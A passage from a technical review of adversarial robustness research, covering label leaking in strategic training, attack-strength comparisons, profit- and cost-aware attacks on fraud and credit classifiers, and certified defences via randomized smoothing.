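For example, suppose the opponent wants bears classified as tulips and beavers classified as lamps. A picture shows a blurry brown animal that could be a bear or a beaver. If the picture contains a faint pattern typical of tulips, the animal must be a bear, because this opponent never pushes beavers towards tulips. A network trained on thousands of such pictures can learn the connection.

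If the opponent has drawn a target at random for each of the 100 classes, each class shares its target with about one other on average. Recognising the target would therefore narrow the 100 possible answers to about two, and the picture would usually be enough to choose between them.

#### Evidence from work on label leaking

Researchers have known about this kind of effect since the early days of adversarial training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained networks on ImageNet pictures altered by a single gradient step away from the true class. The networks then classified altered pictures much more accurately than clean ones. They called this effect "label leaking" and proposed that a single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way that the network learns to recognise.

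The effect they found vanished when the attack took many small steps, presumably because the alterations were more varied. Strategic training uses seven-step attacks, which counts against the same explanation here. But their many-step attack could push a picture of a given class towards any other class. An opponent with one fixed target always pushes bears towards tulips, however many steps it takes, so its alterations may remain predictable.

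*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) shows that networks do learn from images altered towards a fixed wrong class. The researchers altered every image in a training set, kept the original labels, and trained new networks on the result. In one version, they pushed each class towards its own fixed target class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered in this way classified only 7.25% of clean images correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned to treat features of the target class as a sign of the original label, so it misclassified clean images from the target class.

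Fixed targets made a much bigger difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Networks trained on images with fixed targets scored 1.45% on clean images, compared with 36.63% for those trained on images altered to cause any error. Fowl and colleagues suggest that any-error attacks push images into relatively few classes, which makes the added features poor clues to the original label. This would also explain why the strange result in the strategic experiments appears on CIFAR-100, which has many classes.

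Fowl and colleagues altered each image once, before training, whereas strategic training computes new alterations against the current network. A perfect attack would stop adding tulip features once they had begun to suggest "bear" to the network. The leak can therefore persist only if the attack's search is imperfect, which is likely when the search is limited to a few steps.

Accuracy on attacked images may also rise without the classifier reading the label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on these images even when the attack made no use of true labels. It attributes this to training, which can bend the loss around an image so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it instead. This applies most clearly to one-step attacks, but it could contribute here.

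An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by perturbing a picture of a beaver towards tulips, the target for bears. If the classifier has learned to infer the label from the target, it should often answer "bear". If training has only changed the loss, there is no reason to expect that answer over others.

#### Scoring the attack differently

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes a similar problem in a different kind of defence. It examines two methods that protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adjusting its internal representation of an image to undo a suspected attack. CLIP classified 66.5% of clean images correctly across 12 datasets. When testers attacked every image, including those CLIP already misclassified, measured accuracy rose as high as 85.3% and was highest under the strongest attack.

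This again happened because the attack used the true label. The attack pushed each image away from its true class, so when the defence reversed the push, it moved the image towards that class. At its peak, this "corrected" about two-thirds of the images that CLIP had originally got wrong. Without an attack, the same adjustment corrected almost none of them. When *ReACT-CLIP* counted only images that CLIP had originally classified correctly, no setting scored above 66.5%.

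That rule needs a small change for self-interested opponents. A hostile opponent has no reason to attack an image that is already misclassified, but an opponent with a target may want to replace one wrong answer with another. The tester should therefore let this opponent attack every image and keep the alteration only if it produces a target class. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack would then be at most 53.9%.

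The same effect may have raised other results less noticeably, without pushing them above clean accuracy. It may account for some of the gain of 6 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, because the strategically trained network, unlike the adversarially trained one, was trained on one fixed set of targets. When each of the ten classes has a randomly chosen target, knowing the target again narrows the possible answers to about two. Counting only the images classified correctly both before and after the attack would show how much of the gain is real protection.

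The 76.4% accuracy on attacked inputs does have some meaning, though. If attackers can't check whether an attack has worked, a classifier could make good use of the signs of a failed one, much as the spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues did with spammers' disguises. But this helps only on attacked inputs. If one input in 100 is an attack, the network's overall accuracy is about 54.1%, close to its 53.9% accuracy on unattacked inputs, which is the figure that matters to almost everyone who uses it.

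### How strong the attacks were

The GTSRB results have a different problem. With ordinary training, VGG scored 15.4% against the opponent who wanted any error, but only 5.8% against the one who wanted particular errors. Any error the second opponent causes also counts as a success for the first, so the network's true adversarial accuracy is at most 5.8%. On at least 9.6% of all images, the any-error attack failed when it could have succeeded.

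*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) helps to explain why this happens. An ordinary attack raises the loss for the true class and tends to move towards whichever wrong class is easiest to approach at first. That class may be just outside the perturbation budget, while another in a different direction is within it. In a simple constructed example, searching separately towards each wrong class always succeeded, while an ordinary attack with two random starts succeeded 75% of the time. In a more extreme example, the ordinary attack succeeded only 25% of the time.

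AutoAttack, the standard test, is less exposed to this problem. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two of AutoAttack's four attacks aim at particular wrong classes, one aims at any error, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a wide network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and reported 51.31% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack. The network was trained with a fast method that uses single-step attacks, and the gap may be smaller for other networks. Still, the 45.5% that Ehrenberg and colleagues measured for ResNet18 with a 20-step attack is probably too high.

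The strategic accuracies may also be too high, because the attack tries only one target even when the opponent has several. Even when the opponent has only one target, more steps or several random starts might find attacks that the test missed.

The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable than the individual figures, because both were tested with the same kind of attack. But it could still be wrong, because the strategically trained network had also been trained against that kind of attack. Defences can do very badly against attacks they weren't built for. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists 98 defences for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Four of them have an accuracy below 2% under AutoAttack, though all four classify about 90% of clean images correctly.

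### Comparison with the best adversarially trained models

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since it became the standard defence, so a fair judgement of strategic training depends on which version it is compared with. The table compares the baseline of Ehrenberg and colleagues with four adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The extra images in the second column come from generative models.

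| Network | Extra synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (Ehrenberg baseline) | – | 79.8 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-18, 2022 | None | 80.24 | 51.06 |
| ResNet-18, 2022 | None | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| PreActResNet-18, 2021 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The baseline's 45.5% would put it around 78th among the 98 models on the list, though the others were tested against a stronger attack. In the third row, better adversarial training adds about 6 points of clean accuracy and 7 points of adversarial accuracy for a network of the same size, without extra images. Both gains are similar in size to what strategic training gained against a one-target opponent, but they require no knowledge of what the opponent wants.

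The baseline also loses more clean accuracy than is usual for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 13.3 points below that of the ordinarily trained ResNet18, whereas Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 points between adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at this budget and ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. A better adversarial method might therefore have kept some of the accuracy that strategic training recovers.

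The model in the last row has a higher clean accuracy than the ordinarily trained ResNet18 (93.68% against 93.1%), but it is a far larger network and was trained on 300 million more images. Its adversarial accuracy, the lowest that any attack on RobustBench has produced, is 73.71%. This is higher than the baseline's average of 69.9% against opponents with only one target.

This model was published in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on CIFAR-10. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. But RobustBench ranks that model second because an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

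On CIFAR-100, the best model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and an adversarial accuracy of 42.66%. The 38 models that Bunzel examined had an average clean accuracy of 66.6%. The strategically trained network with one known target reached 53.9%, well below both clean accuracies, even though it faced a much more limited opponent than those models did.

No published work appears to have tested strategic training at the level of these leading models, although it could use the same large network and synthetic images, with strategic attacks in place of any-error attacks.

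However, Bunzel gives accuracies of 95.3% to 96.0% for similar wide networks with ordinary training, so the best adversarially trained model has only about two points of clean accuracy left to recover, compared with 13 for ResNet18.

The damage from one-target opponents would probably be smaller too. On ResNet18, they did 29% as much damage as the any-error opponent, on average. If the proportion were the same for the best model, they would lower its accuracy from about 94% to 88% without strategic training. This is a rough extrapolation from one small network to a very large one, but it suggests that strategic training could prevent at most about six points of damage from such an opponent. Opponents with many targets do more damage, but knowing the incentives helped ResNet18 least against them.

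## Attackers who weigh profit against cost

In the image experiments, every change within the attack budget was free, and every successful attack on a given class was equally valuable. A fraudster has to pay for changes, and some frauds bring in far more than others. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) presents a defence that accounts for both. It is designed for tabular data, the rows of numbers and categories that banks and platforms use to detect fraud, bad loans and fake accounts.

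Fraud detection tasks usually have two classes, so a utility matrix adds little, but attacks differ in how much money is at stake. The limits on visible change used for images don't suit transaction data either. There is no clear way to judge whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a more visible change than raising a payment from $200 to $201, and the fraudster only needs the change to be affordable.

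### A separate budget for each input

Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of altering input $x$ to $x'$, and $g(x)$ the attacker's gain if the classifier then gives the wanted answer. The utility of a successful attack is its profit, $g(x)-c(x,x')$. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least a margin $\tau\geq 0$. Rearranging this condition gives the most that the attacker will spend:

$$c(x,x')\leq\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(g(x)-\tau,\,0\big)$$

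This is an attack budget, but each input now has its own. For two card transactions, where the gain is the amount of the payment, the budgets are:

| Margin $\tau$ | Budget for a $200 transaction | Budget for a $2,000 transaction |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | $2,000 |
| $50 | $150 | $1,950 |
| $500 | $0 | $1,500 |

An attacker who wants a profit of at least $500 ignores the $200 transaction, because it would bring in too little even if the disguise cost nothing. An attacker with a fixed budget of $100 for every input would behave much more oddly, spending $100 to push through a $50 payment but giving up on a $2,000 payment if the disguise cost $101.

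A best-responding attacker would make the most profitable change, whereas this attacker accepts any change that reaches the margin. Both attackers succeed on the same inputs, because if any change reaches the margin, the most profitable one does too.

### What the defender has to assume

In the model, an attacker's total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. For IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online transactions, Kireev and colleagues set the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the type of payment card at $20, so changing all three costs $20.30. They based the card price on darknet markets and the other two on the effort involved.

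Calculating the cost of each attack separately can overstate an attacker's costs, because one expense can cover many attacks. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simple model in which an attacker pays once to develop an exploit and then profits from every victim. Similarly, a fraudster who buys a card for $20 and uses it for ten purchases spends only $2 on the card per purchase.

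The second assumption is that altering a transaction doesn't change the attacker's gain from it. The third is that the defender knows a lower bound on the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that this is enough, because if changes really cost more than the defender thinks, the attacker can afford fewer of them than training covered. In the lending example, by contrast, overestimating how far people could move caused errors because the lender relied on qualified applicants to move.

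The defender must likewise avoid underestimating the gain or overestimating the margin, since either mistake makes $\varepsilon(x)$ too small. Cautious estimates of all three quantities enlarge the budgets and may reduce accuracy. Kireev and colleagues call the need for these estimates the main limitation of their work.

Defenders can observe some prices directly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. The list price is a reasonable lower bound on the attacker's cost per account, because some purchases fail. With one large provider, only 21% of the researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded.

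Other prices are guesswork. In HomeCredit, a dataset of about 300,000 loan applicants, some features are credit scores from outside agencies. Applicants can raise such scores by "piggybacking", which means paying to join a stranger's well-kept credit account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each purchase costs $10,000 and halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so that moving from $x$ to $x'$ costs

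$$c(x,x')=10{,}000\times\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

Under the halving rule, going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers reach a better credit category after buying into one account. Since most borrowers stay in the same category, the rule probably overstates what a purchase achieves, which is a safe error for the defender. But the $10,000 price is only an illustration, and the defender would be exposed if the real price were lower.

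The risk of punishment also deters attackers. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models an audit as raising the cost of faking a feature by the probability of detection times the penalty. A $20 card change with a 2% risk of a $1,000 penalty therefore effectively costs $40.

### Searching for a profitable change

Gradient steps can't switch a phone from Android to iPhone, because there is nothing in between. Kireev and colleagues instead treat every possible version of the input as a point in a network, with a link between two versions that differ in one feature. The search starts at the original input and follows links until the classifier gives the wanted answer. At each step, it chooses the change with the highest value of

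$$\frac{\text{increase in the classifier's score for the wanted answer}}{\text{cost of the change}}$$

It rejects any version whose total cost exceeds the budget. For example, suppose the score for "legitimate" is 0.30 and must exceed 0.50, and that the effects of the changes add up:

| Change | Increase in score | Cost | Increase per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | 0.04 | $0.10 | 0.40 |
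| Email domain | 0.06 | $0.20 | 0.30 |
| Card type | 0.25 | $20.00 | 0.0125 |

The search changes the device, then the email domain, and finally the card, which brings the score to 0.65 at a cost of $20.30. Changing only the card would have been enough and would have cost $20, so the profit on a $200 transaction is $179.70 instead of $180.

The greedy search usually wasted little in the experiments. Across all models, its attacks cost 1.8 times as much on average as the cheapest successful changes found by exhaustive search, but the median attack cost the minimum. A few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum, which raised the average. These rare failures matter little when the gain is large.

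### Making training feasible

The search needs thousands of queries to the classifier and can take seconds per input. Even at one second each, altering 600,000 transactions once would take a week, and training requires altering them again every time the classifier changes.

Kireev and colleagues therefore let the training attack make changes that are impossible in reality. They represent a categorical feature with four possible values as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. The training attack may also use values in between, at a proportional cost, so going halfway from one email domain to another costs $0.10 instead of $0.20. If some switches are cheaper than others, the lowest price applies to every switch. For numerical features, increases and decreases can have different prices.

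Costs under these rules never exceed the true costs, so every real attack within the budget remains possible. The relaxed problem also has a smooth set of allowed changes, so projected gradient descent is usable again. After each step, the algorithm reduces the changes until their total cost is at most $\varepsilon(x)$. All features share this budget, so money spent on the email domain is not available for the card, whereas each pixel in the image experiments had its own limit.

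The drawback is that the classifier also trains against attacks nobody could carry out. For example, the cost limit doesn't keep feature values between 0 and 1. With a budget of $30 and a price of $0.10 per device change, the training attack can move the device feature 300 times as far as a real change would. Defending against such inputs may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

The method also needs a classifier with gradients, which rules out the decision-tree models that are common in finance. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) later addressed robustness for categorical data and for models other than deep networks.

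### Results for bots, fraud and credit

The third dataset, TwitterBot, describes more than 3,400 accounts run by people or bots. In TwitterBot, the attacker's gain is the account's number of followers; in IEEE-CIS, it is the payment amount; and in HomeCredit, it is the loan amount. Counting the whole loan as gain makes sense for a borrower who never intends to repay, but it greatly overstates what an ordinary applicant gains from a wrong approval.

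On HomeCredit, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features. The assumed prices range from $0.10 for applying on a different weekday to $1,000 for a fake diploma, with a new phone number at $10 and the temporary transfer of a car at $100.

Kireev and colleagues attacked logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. They compared their defences with an undefended model, called the clean baseline, and with a masked baseline. The masked baseline replaces every feature the attacker can change with zero, in both training and use, so changing those features cannot affect its predictions.

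| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Masked accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.2 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.755 | 0.685 | 7.0 |
| HomeCredit | 0.680 | 0.556 | 12.4 |

The last column shows the most accuracy that a defence could save compared with ignoring the features attackers can change. This is almost zero on TwitterBot, so Kireev and colleagues tested no defence there. Image classifiers can't ignore what attackers can change, because an attacker can change every pixel.

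Against undefended models, attackers with a fixed budget made an average profit per successful attack of roughly $10 to $125 on IEEE-CIS, depending on the model, and $400,000 to $600,000 on HomeCredit. The IEEE-CIS profit was highest against TabNet, where attackers could turn nearly all test inputs into successful attacks. The HomeCredit profits were close to the value of the loans because the changes cost little by comparison.

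Training with the budgets $\varepsilon(x)$ reduced the success rate and profit of profit-seeking attackers on both datasets. On IEEE-CIS, attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the margin used in training. On HomeCredit, however, models trained with margins below \$500,000 still let through some attackers who wanted more than that margin. A margin of \$1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

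That last result is surprising because a $1 million margin gives every loan of $1 million or less a training budget of zero. The model probably learned from the largest loans to rely less on features that are cheap to change, and this carried over to smaller loans.

Kireev and colleagues also let the attacker change the payment amount on IEEE-CIS, at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar. The extra gain cancels this cost, so the attacker can raise the payment to mislead the classifier without losing profit. Profit-based training still gave better protection than no defence, but the earlier pattern did not hold, as some models trained with a large margin resisted attacks better than models trained with a small one. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the training's assumption that the attacker's gain is fixed.

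### Preparing for the wrong kind of attacker

A defender may not know whether attackers have a fixed budget or adjust their spending to the gain. Kireev and colleagues tested both wrong assumptions and found that wrongly assuming a fixed budget is much worse. Training against profit-seekers also improved resistance to fixed-budget attackers on both datasets, IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit. Training against a fixed budget helped against profit-seekers on IEEE-CIS but hardly at all on HomeCredit, and with a training budget of $4,000 it increased their profit.

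The budgets explain most of this asymmetry. Suppose training works perfectly, so that an attack can succeed only if it costs more than the training budget. The profit from a successful attack is then limited as follows:

$$\text{Fixed budget } \varepsilon:\quad \text{profit}<g(x)-\varepsilon\qquad\qquad\text{Budget } \varepsilon(x):\quad \text{profit}\leq\tau$$

When a defence is built for a fixed attack budget, the most an attacker can profit rises with the value of the target. A defence built for attacks costing up to $10,000, the largest fixed training budget listed for HomeCredit, can leave almost $590,000 of profit on a $600,000 loan. An attacker who would accept a profit of $10,000 is willing to spend $590,000 on that loan, which is 59 times the budget the defence was built for.

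On IEEE-CIS, a fixed budget works better because all three changes together cost only $20.30. A defence built for $30 therefore covers everything an attacker can do, however valuable the transaction. But a classifier that resists every combination of the three features can't make real use of them, so it has no advantage over masking them. In the experiment, training with a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that the masked baseline was the better choice.

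Conversely, a classifier trained with margin $\tau$ should withstand an attacker with a fixed budget $B$ on every input worth at least $\tau+B$. If the margin is $300,000 and the attacker can spend $10,000, the classifier should withstand the attack on every loan of $310,000 or more. This fits the finding that even loose margins gave considerable protection on HomeCredit.

One plausible explanation for the rise in profit at $4,000 is that training made the model rely on the wrong features. A budget of $4,000 buys four fake documents but covers less than half the price of one credit-score purchase. Training would therefore teach the model to distrust documents and depend more on credit scores, which a profit-seeker with several hundred thousand dollars to spend can easily change.

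The other explanation is that the reported profit is an average over successful attacks, so it rises when a defence blocks the least valuable ones. Suppose attackers succeed on 50 loans of $100,000 and 50 of $900,000, at negligible cost. Their average profit is $500,000. If a defence stops all the attacks on the small loans, the average rises to $900,000, although the total falls from $50 million to $45 million. The reported increase is therefore consistent with a defence that fails on the most valuable loans, but it doesn't prove that the defence made attackers richer overall.

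Kireev and colleagues recommend the profit-based defence when the attacker's objective is unknown. At the same accuracy, it consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than fixed-budget training did. Against fixed-budget attackers, fixed-budget training did better when the attacker's budget was small, and profit-based training did better when it was large.

The advantage comes from giving valuable inputs large budgets, and it would disappear where gains are small. If the training margin is $50, a $40 payment has a budget of zero, but a vandal who wants to embarrass the bank and is willing to lose money could disguise that payment for ten cents. The strategic training used for images covers only some of the attacks that adversarial training covers, whereas profit-based training removes attacks on low-value inputs and adds attacks on high-value ones.

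### Later work on economic attackers

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between fixed and profit-based budgets. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the reasoning, but it mostly considers attackers who face costs or constraints and have no gains to weigh against them.

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied 11,055 websites described by 30 features. They scored each change to a feature by the effort it takes: 1 or 2 for changes that take hours or days, such as getting a new security certificate, and 4 or 8 for those that take weeks or months, such as building up web traffic. For all four models they tested, the easiest successful disguise had a median score of 2, and three low-effort features accounted for more than 80% of the changes.

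They conclude that the price of changing features limits robustness more than the type of model does. They also prove that if a single change at the lowest price can disguise a given share of sites, attackers don't need to spend more to disguise that share. This holds for any classifier with that weakness, but a classifier that ignores the cheap features doesn't have it. The result supports using masking as a baseline, but it doesn't show that training against disguises would fail, because none of the four models had been trained that way.

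Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, also found that an attack's success depends heavily on whether attackers can change the features that predict fraud. On IEEE-CIS, an attack that could alter any feature changed the classification of an average of 93.7 test transactions while keeping them valid. Restricting the attack to features a fraudster controls lowered the number to 4.3. On Lending Club loan data, the same restriction raised the number from 2,071 to 2,832.

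Different budgets explain why the figure of 4.3 seems to contradict the near-total success of attacks on TabNet with only three features. Zeng and colleagues allow each number to shift by at most 0.1. Switching card type means turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and their attack rounds such small shifts back to the original card. Their budget therefore excludes a change that a fraudster can buy for $20. They describe it as a stress test and call for budgets based on money and profit.

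In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) gave attackers a goal but no costs. Their main attacks take loans that later defaulted and change only features that applicants can influence, such as income, so that the model predicts repayment. They measured how often a model ranks a repaid loan above a defaulted one. For one network, this was 90.5% without an attack and 86.8% under attack. After training with a one-step attack, it was 98.0% under the same attack.

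As on CIFAR-100, the attack made the task easier. Only defaulted loans were altered, so the alteration identified them. Niewzwaag and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to a fixed shift that the model learns to recognise. When random corruption affected the features of both repaid and defaulted loans, the trained network scored 85.8%, slightly below the undefended network's 86.4%. On unaltered loans, the trained network was more accurate than the undefended one (84.6% against 82.4%) but caught fewer defaults (68.4% against 75.9%), which is a poor trade-off for a lender who loses more from a default than from a refusal.

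Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, found that an attacker's small alterations raised a lender's expected loss by about 5%. The attacker was trying to cause any error, so the figure measures the lender's loss, not what a borrower could gain.

Attackers may also take a risk each time they test what works. The greedy search queries the classifier thousands of times without penalty, but Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that every query to a bank's fraud detector is a real transaction, and a failed one can get the card blocked. They built an attack that learns from its own successes and failures under this restriction, and it was still effective against two fraud detection systems. The attack's reward is 1 for every fraud that gets through, so a $200 fraud counts as much as a $2,000 one.

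## What can be proved: certificates and learnability

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can cause a given error by one trained classifier on one image. Learning theory deals with the more general question of whether a classifier that withstands manipulation on its training examples will also withstand it on new ones.

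### Certificates for chosen errors

The cost matrix of Zhang and Evans records how much each error harms the defender, and their certificates cover only errors with a positive cost. For an image of true class $y$, let $\Omega_y$ be the set of wrong classes with a positive entry in row $y$. The image is certified if no change within the budget can make the classifier assign it to a class in $\Omega_y$.

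Checking this exactly is too hard for most networks. Each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones, so its graph bends at zero, and the bends of all the units combine in a huge number of ways. Zhang and Evans used an existing method that replaces each bend with a slightly larger region bounded by straight lines. This gives a larger but simpler set of possible outputs, over which a computer can find a lower limit for the true class's lead over each class in $\Omega_y$. If every limit is positive, the certificate holds. Because the set is larger than the real one, some robust images fail the test, but no non-robust image passes. The computation required can grow with the square of the network's size, which restricted the method to small networks.

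*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* extends the idea to large networks. The paper treats a zero entry in the cost matrix as an error that attackers have little reason to cause, so $\Omega_y$ corresponds to the opponent's target classes.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers change slowly as the input changes:

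1. Add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Let the original network classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

If someone alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original, so the votes can't change much. Let $p$ be a class's share of the votes, and let $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the point on a standard normal distribution with probability $p$ below it. A change of length $d$ can move $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $d/\sigma$, where $d$ is the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values).

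In the worst case, the true class falls by $d/\sigma$ on this scale while a target class rises by the same amount. The target can't win until the two meet, which gives the certified radius:

$$r_{\text{target}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_y)-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k\in\Omega_y}p_k\Big)\Big]$$

The standard radius has the same formula, except that the maximum runs over every wrong class.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the votes for a picture of a cat are 60% "cat", 30% "dog", 2% "truck" and 8% for the other classes together. The strongest rival is "dog", so the standard radius is

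$$0.25\times\big[0.253-(-0.524)\big]\approx 0.19$$

If the opponent only wants cats classified as trucks, the radius is

$$0.25\times\big[0.253-(-2.054)\big]\approx 0.58$$

The restricted radius is never smaller than the standard one, because no target class can have more votes than the wrong class with the most votes. The two radii are equal when that class is itself a target. Here that class is dog, so the radius stays at 0.19 even if we know that the opponent wants cats classified as dogs.

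The larger radius certifies only that the opponent can't get the picture classified as "truck". A change of length 0.5, which is within that radius, could reduce the votes for "cat" to 23% and raise those for "truck" to at most 15%, but it could also raise the votes for "dog" to 68%. An opponent aiming for "truck" might therefore still get the picture misclassified as "dog".

The certificate holds regardless of how well the opponent searches. It also covers any opponent whose target classes all lie in $\Omega_y$, so a defender who is unsure of the opponent's incentives can include every class that a possible opponent might want. However, choosing the right row of the matrix requires knowing the true class. The defender knows it for test images, but in deployment the certificate holds only if the classifier labelled the original image correctly.

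#### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares, so the method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. It estimates the winner's share cautiously low and the target classes' shares cautiously high, so that the resulting radius is valid with confidence $1-\alpha$.

The usual procedure for standard certificates estimates only the winner's share of the votes and assumes that all the others go to a single rival. In the cat example, it would assign 40% to that rival and certify a radius of only 0.13, even with perfect estimates. Estimating the target classes' shares directly avoids this assumption but requires wider safety margins because it involves more estimates. The algorithm computes both radii and reports the larger. For one network, with cats as the true class, the usual procedure gave the larger radius for 0.9% of images with one target class and 22.1%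 with nine.

The proof covers each radius separately. Since the algorithm picks the larger of the two, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as $1.5\alpha$, which makes little difference if $\alpha$ is small.

### What the certificates achieved on CIFAR-10

The researchers trained a 56-layer network, used noise with $\sigma=0.5$, and counted the images they could certify against changes of length 0.5. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an opponent making a change of this length can shift all 3,072 values by about 2.3 of the 255 levels each, or a single value by half its range.

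The training method adds two terms to the usual loss to increase the certified radius of images that the classifier already gets right. One term applies to images from classes that the cost matrix doesn't protect, and the other applies to images from protected classes. The second term stops increasing the radius at a larger value than the first, and it gives more weight to errors that have higher costs in the matrix. The table shows the percentage of cat images certified against different sets of errors.

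| Errors to prevent | Methods that ignore costs | Same methods with extra weight on cats | New method | Overall accuracy of new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat as dog | 50.4–58.0 | 67.5–80.4 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| Cat as bird, deer or dog | 33.6–45.2 | 46.2–75.3 | 80.4 | 67.5 |
| Cat as anything else | 17.2–27.3 | 26.3–53.5 | 54.8 | 67.5 |

The second column shows how much of the improvement comes from certifying against fewer errors. With no change to its training, the simplest method that ignores costs certified 22.3% of cats against every error, 33.6% against three errors and 50.4% against one. Training with the cost matrix raised the last figure to 92.4%. When the matrix covers every error on cats, the new method is only slightly better than the best of the older methods with extra weight on cats.

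The methods that ignore costs had an overall accuracy of 65.4% to 66.9%, so protecting cats doesn't appear to have made the classifier less accurate. But all these accuracies are far below the 93.1% that ResNet18 reached with ordinary training, because smoothing requires the network to classify very noisy images. With half as much noise, and certificates for changes half as large, the new method certified 93.5% of cats against "dog" at an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 92.4% and 61.2% for the method of Zhang and Evans.

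Overall accuracy also hides added errors on other classes. When the matrix covered every error on cats, the classifier got 11.1% of unaltered cat pictures wrong, down from 40.1% with an older method, but it classified 44.3% of unaltered dog pictures as cats, up from 13.6%. It had become much more likely to answer "cat", much as the lender moves its threshold to guard against applicants who raise their scores. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* treats the extra errors on dogs as acceptable because the matrix gives them no cost. A defender who set their cost to zero only because no attacker wants them might disagree, since these errors happen without any attack.

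The balance also depends on the weight given to the two extra terms. Raising it from 1 to 6 increased the certified share from 22% to 81% but lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. On the full ImageNet collection, the method certified 84% of street signs against every error, compared with 52% to 70% for methods that ignore costs. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 53.4% compared with 54.4% to 58.5% for those methods.

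The guarantee covers only the listed errors, and only changes within the stated L2 radius. The radius would have to be about 1.74 to cover every change allowed by the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. In these experiments, the cost-sensitive method kept its advantage up to a radius of about 1.5, and beyond that all the methods failed.

### Learning from a finite number of examples

Low error on the training examples carries over to new ones only if the available classifiers aren't too flexible. The standard measure of flexibility for two-class problems is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers can give every possible combination of answers. Classifiers that accept every score above a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because the threshold can be set to accept or reject a score of 0.4, but no threshold accepts 0.4 and rejects 0.6.

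If the VC dimension is a finite number $d$, then a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough to find a classifier whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest available, with probability $1-\delta$. This holds for any distribution of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution, and the problem is unlearnable in this sense.

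Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension by counting the combinations of answers that classifiers can give after people have manipulated their features. It depends on which classifiers are available, what feature changes cost, and which preferences people may have. If everyone wants the positive answer, it measures the classifiers' flexibility in the standard model of strategic classification. If people may want either answer equally strongly, it equals the adversarial VC dimension, which other researchers defined in 2018 for opponents who want to cause any error. The formula for the number of examples applies in both cases, with the strategic VC dimension in place of $d$.

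Manipulation need not increase the amount of data required to learn a linear classifier. With $n$ features, the ordinary VC dimension is $n+1$, and the strategic VC dimension is no higher for any bounded set of preferences if a given change costs everyone the same. If the cost can differ arbitrarily from person to person, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite with only two features, even when everyone wants the positive answer.

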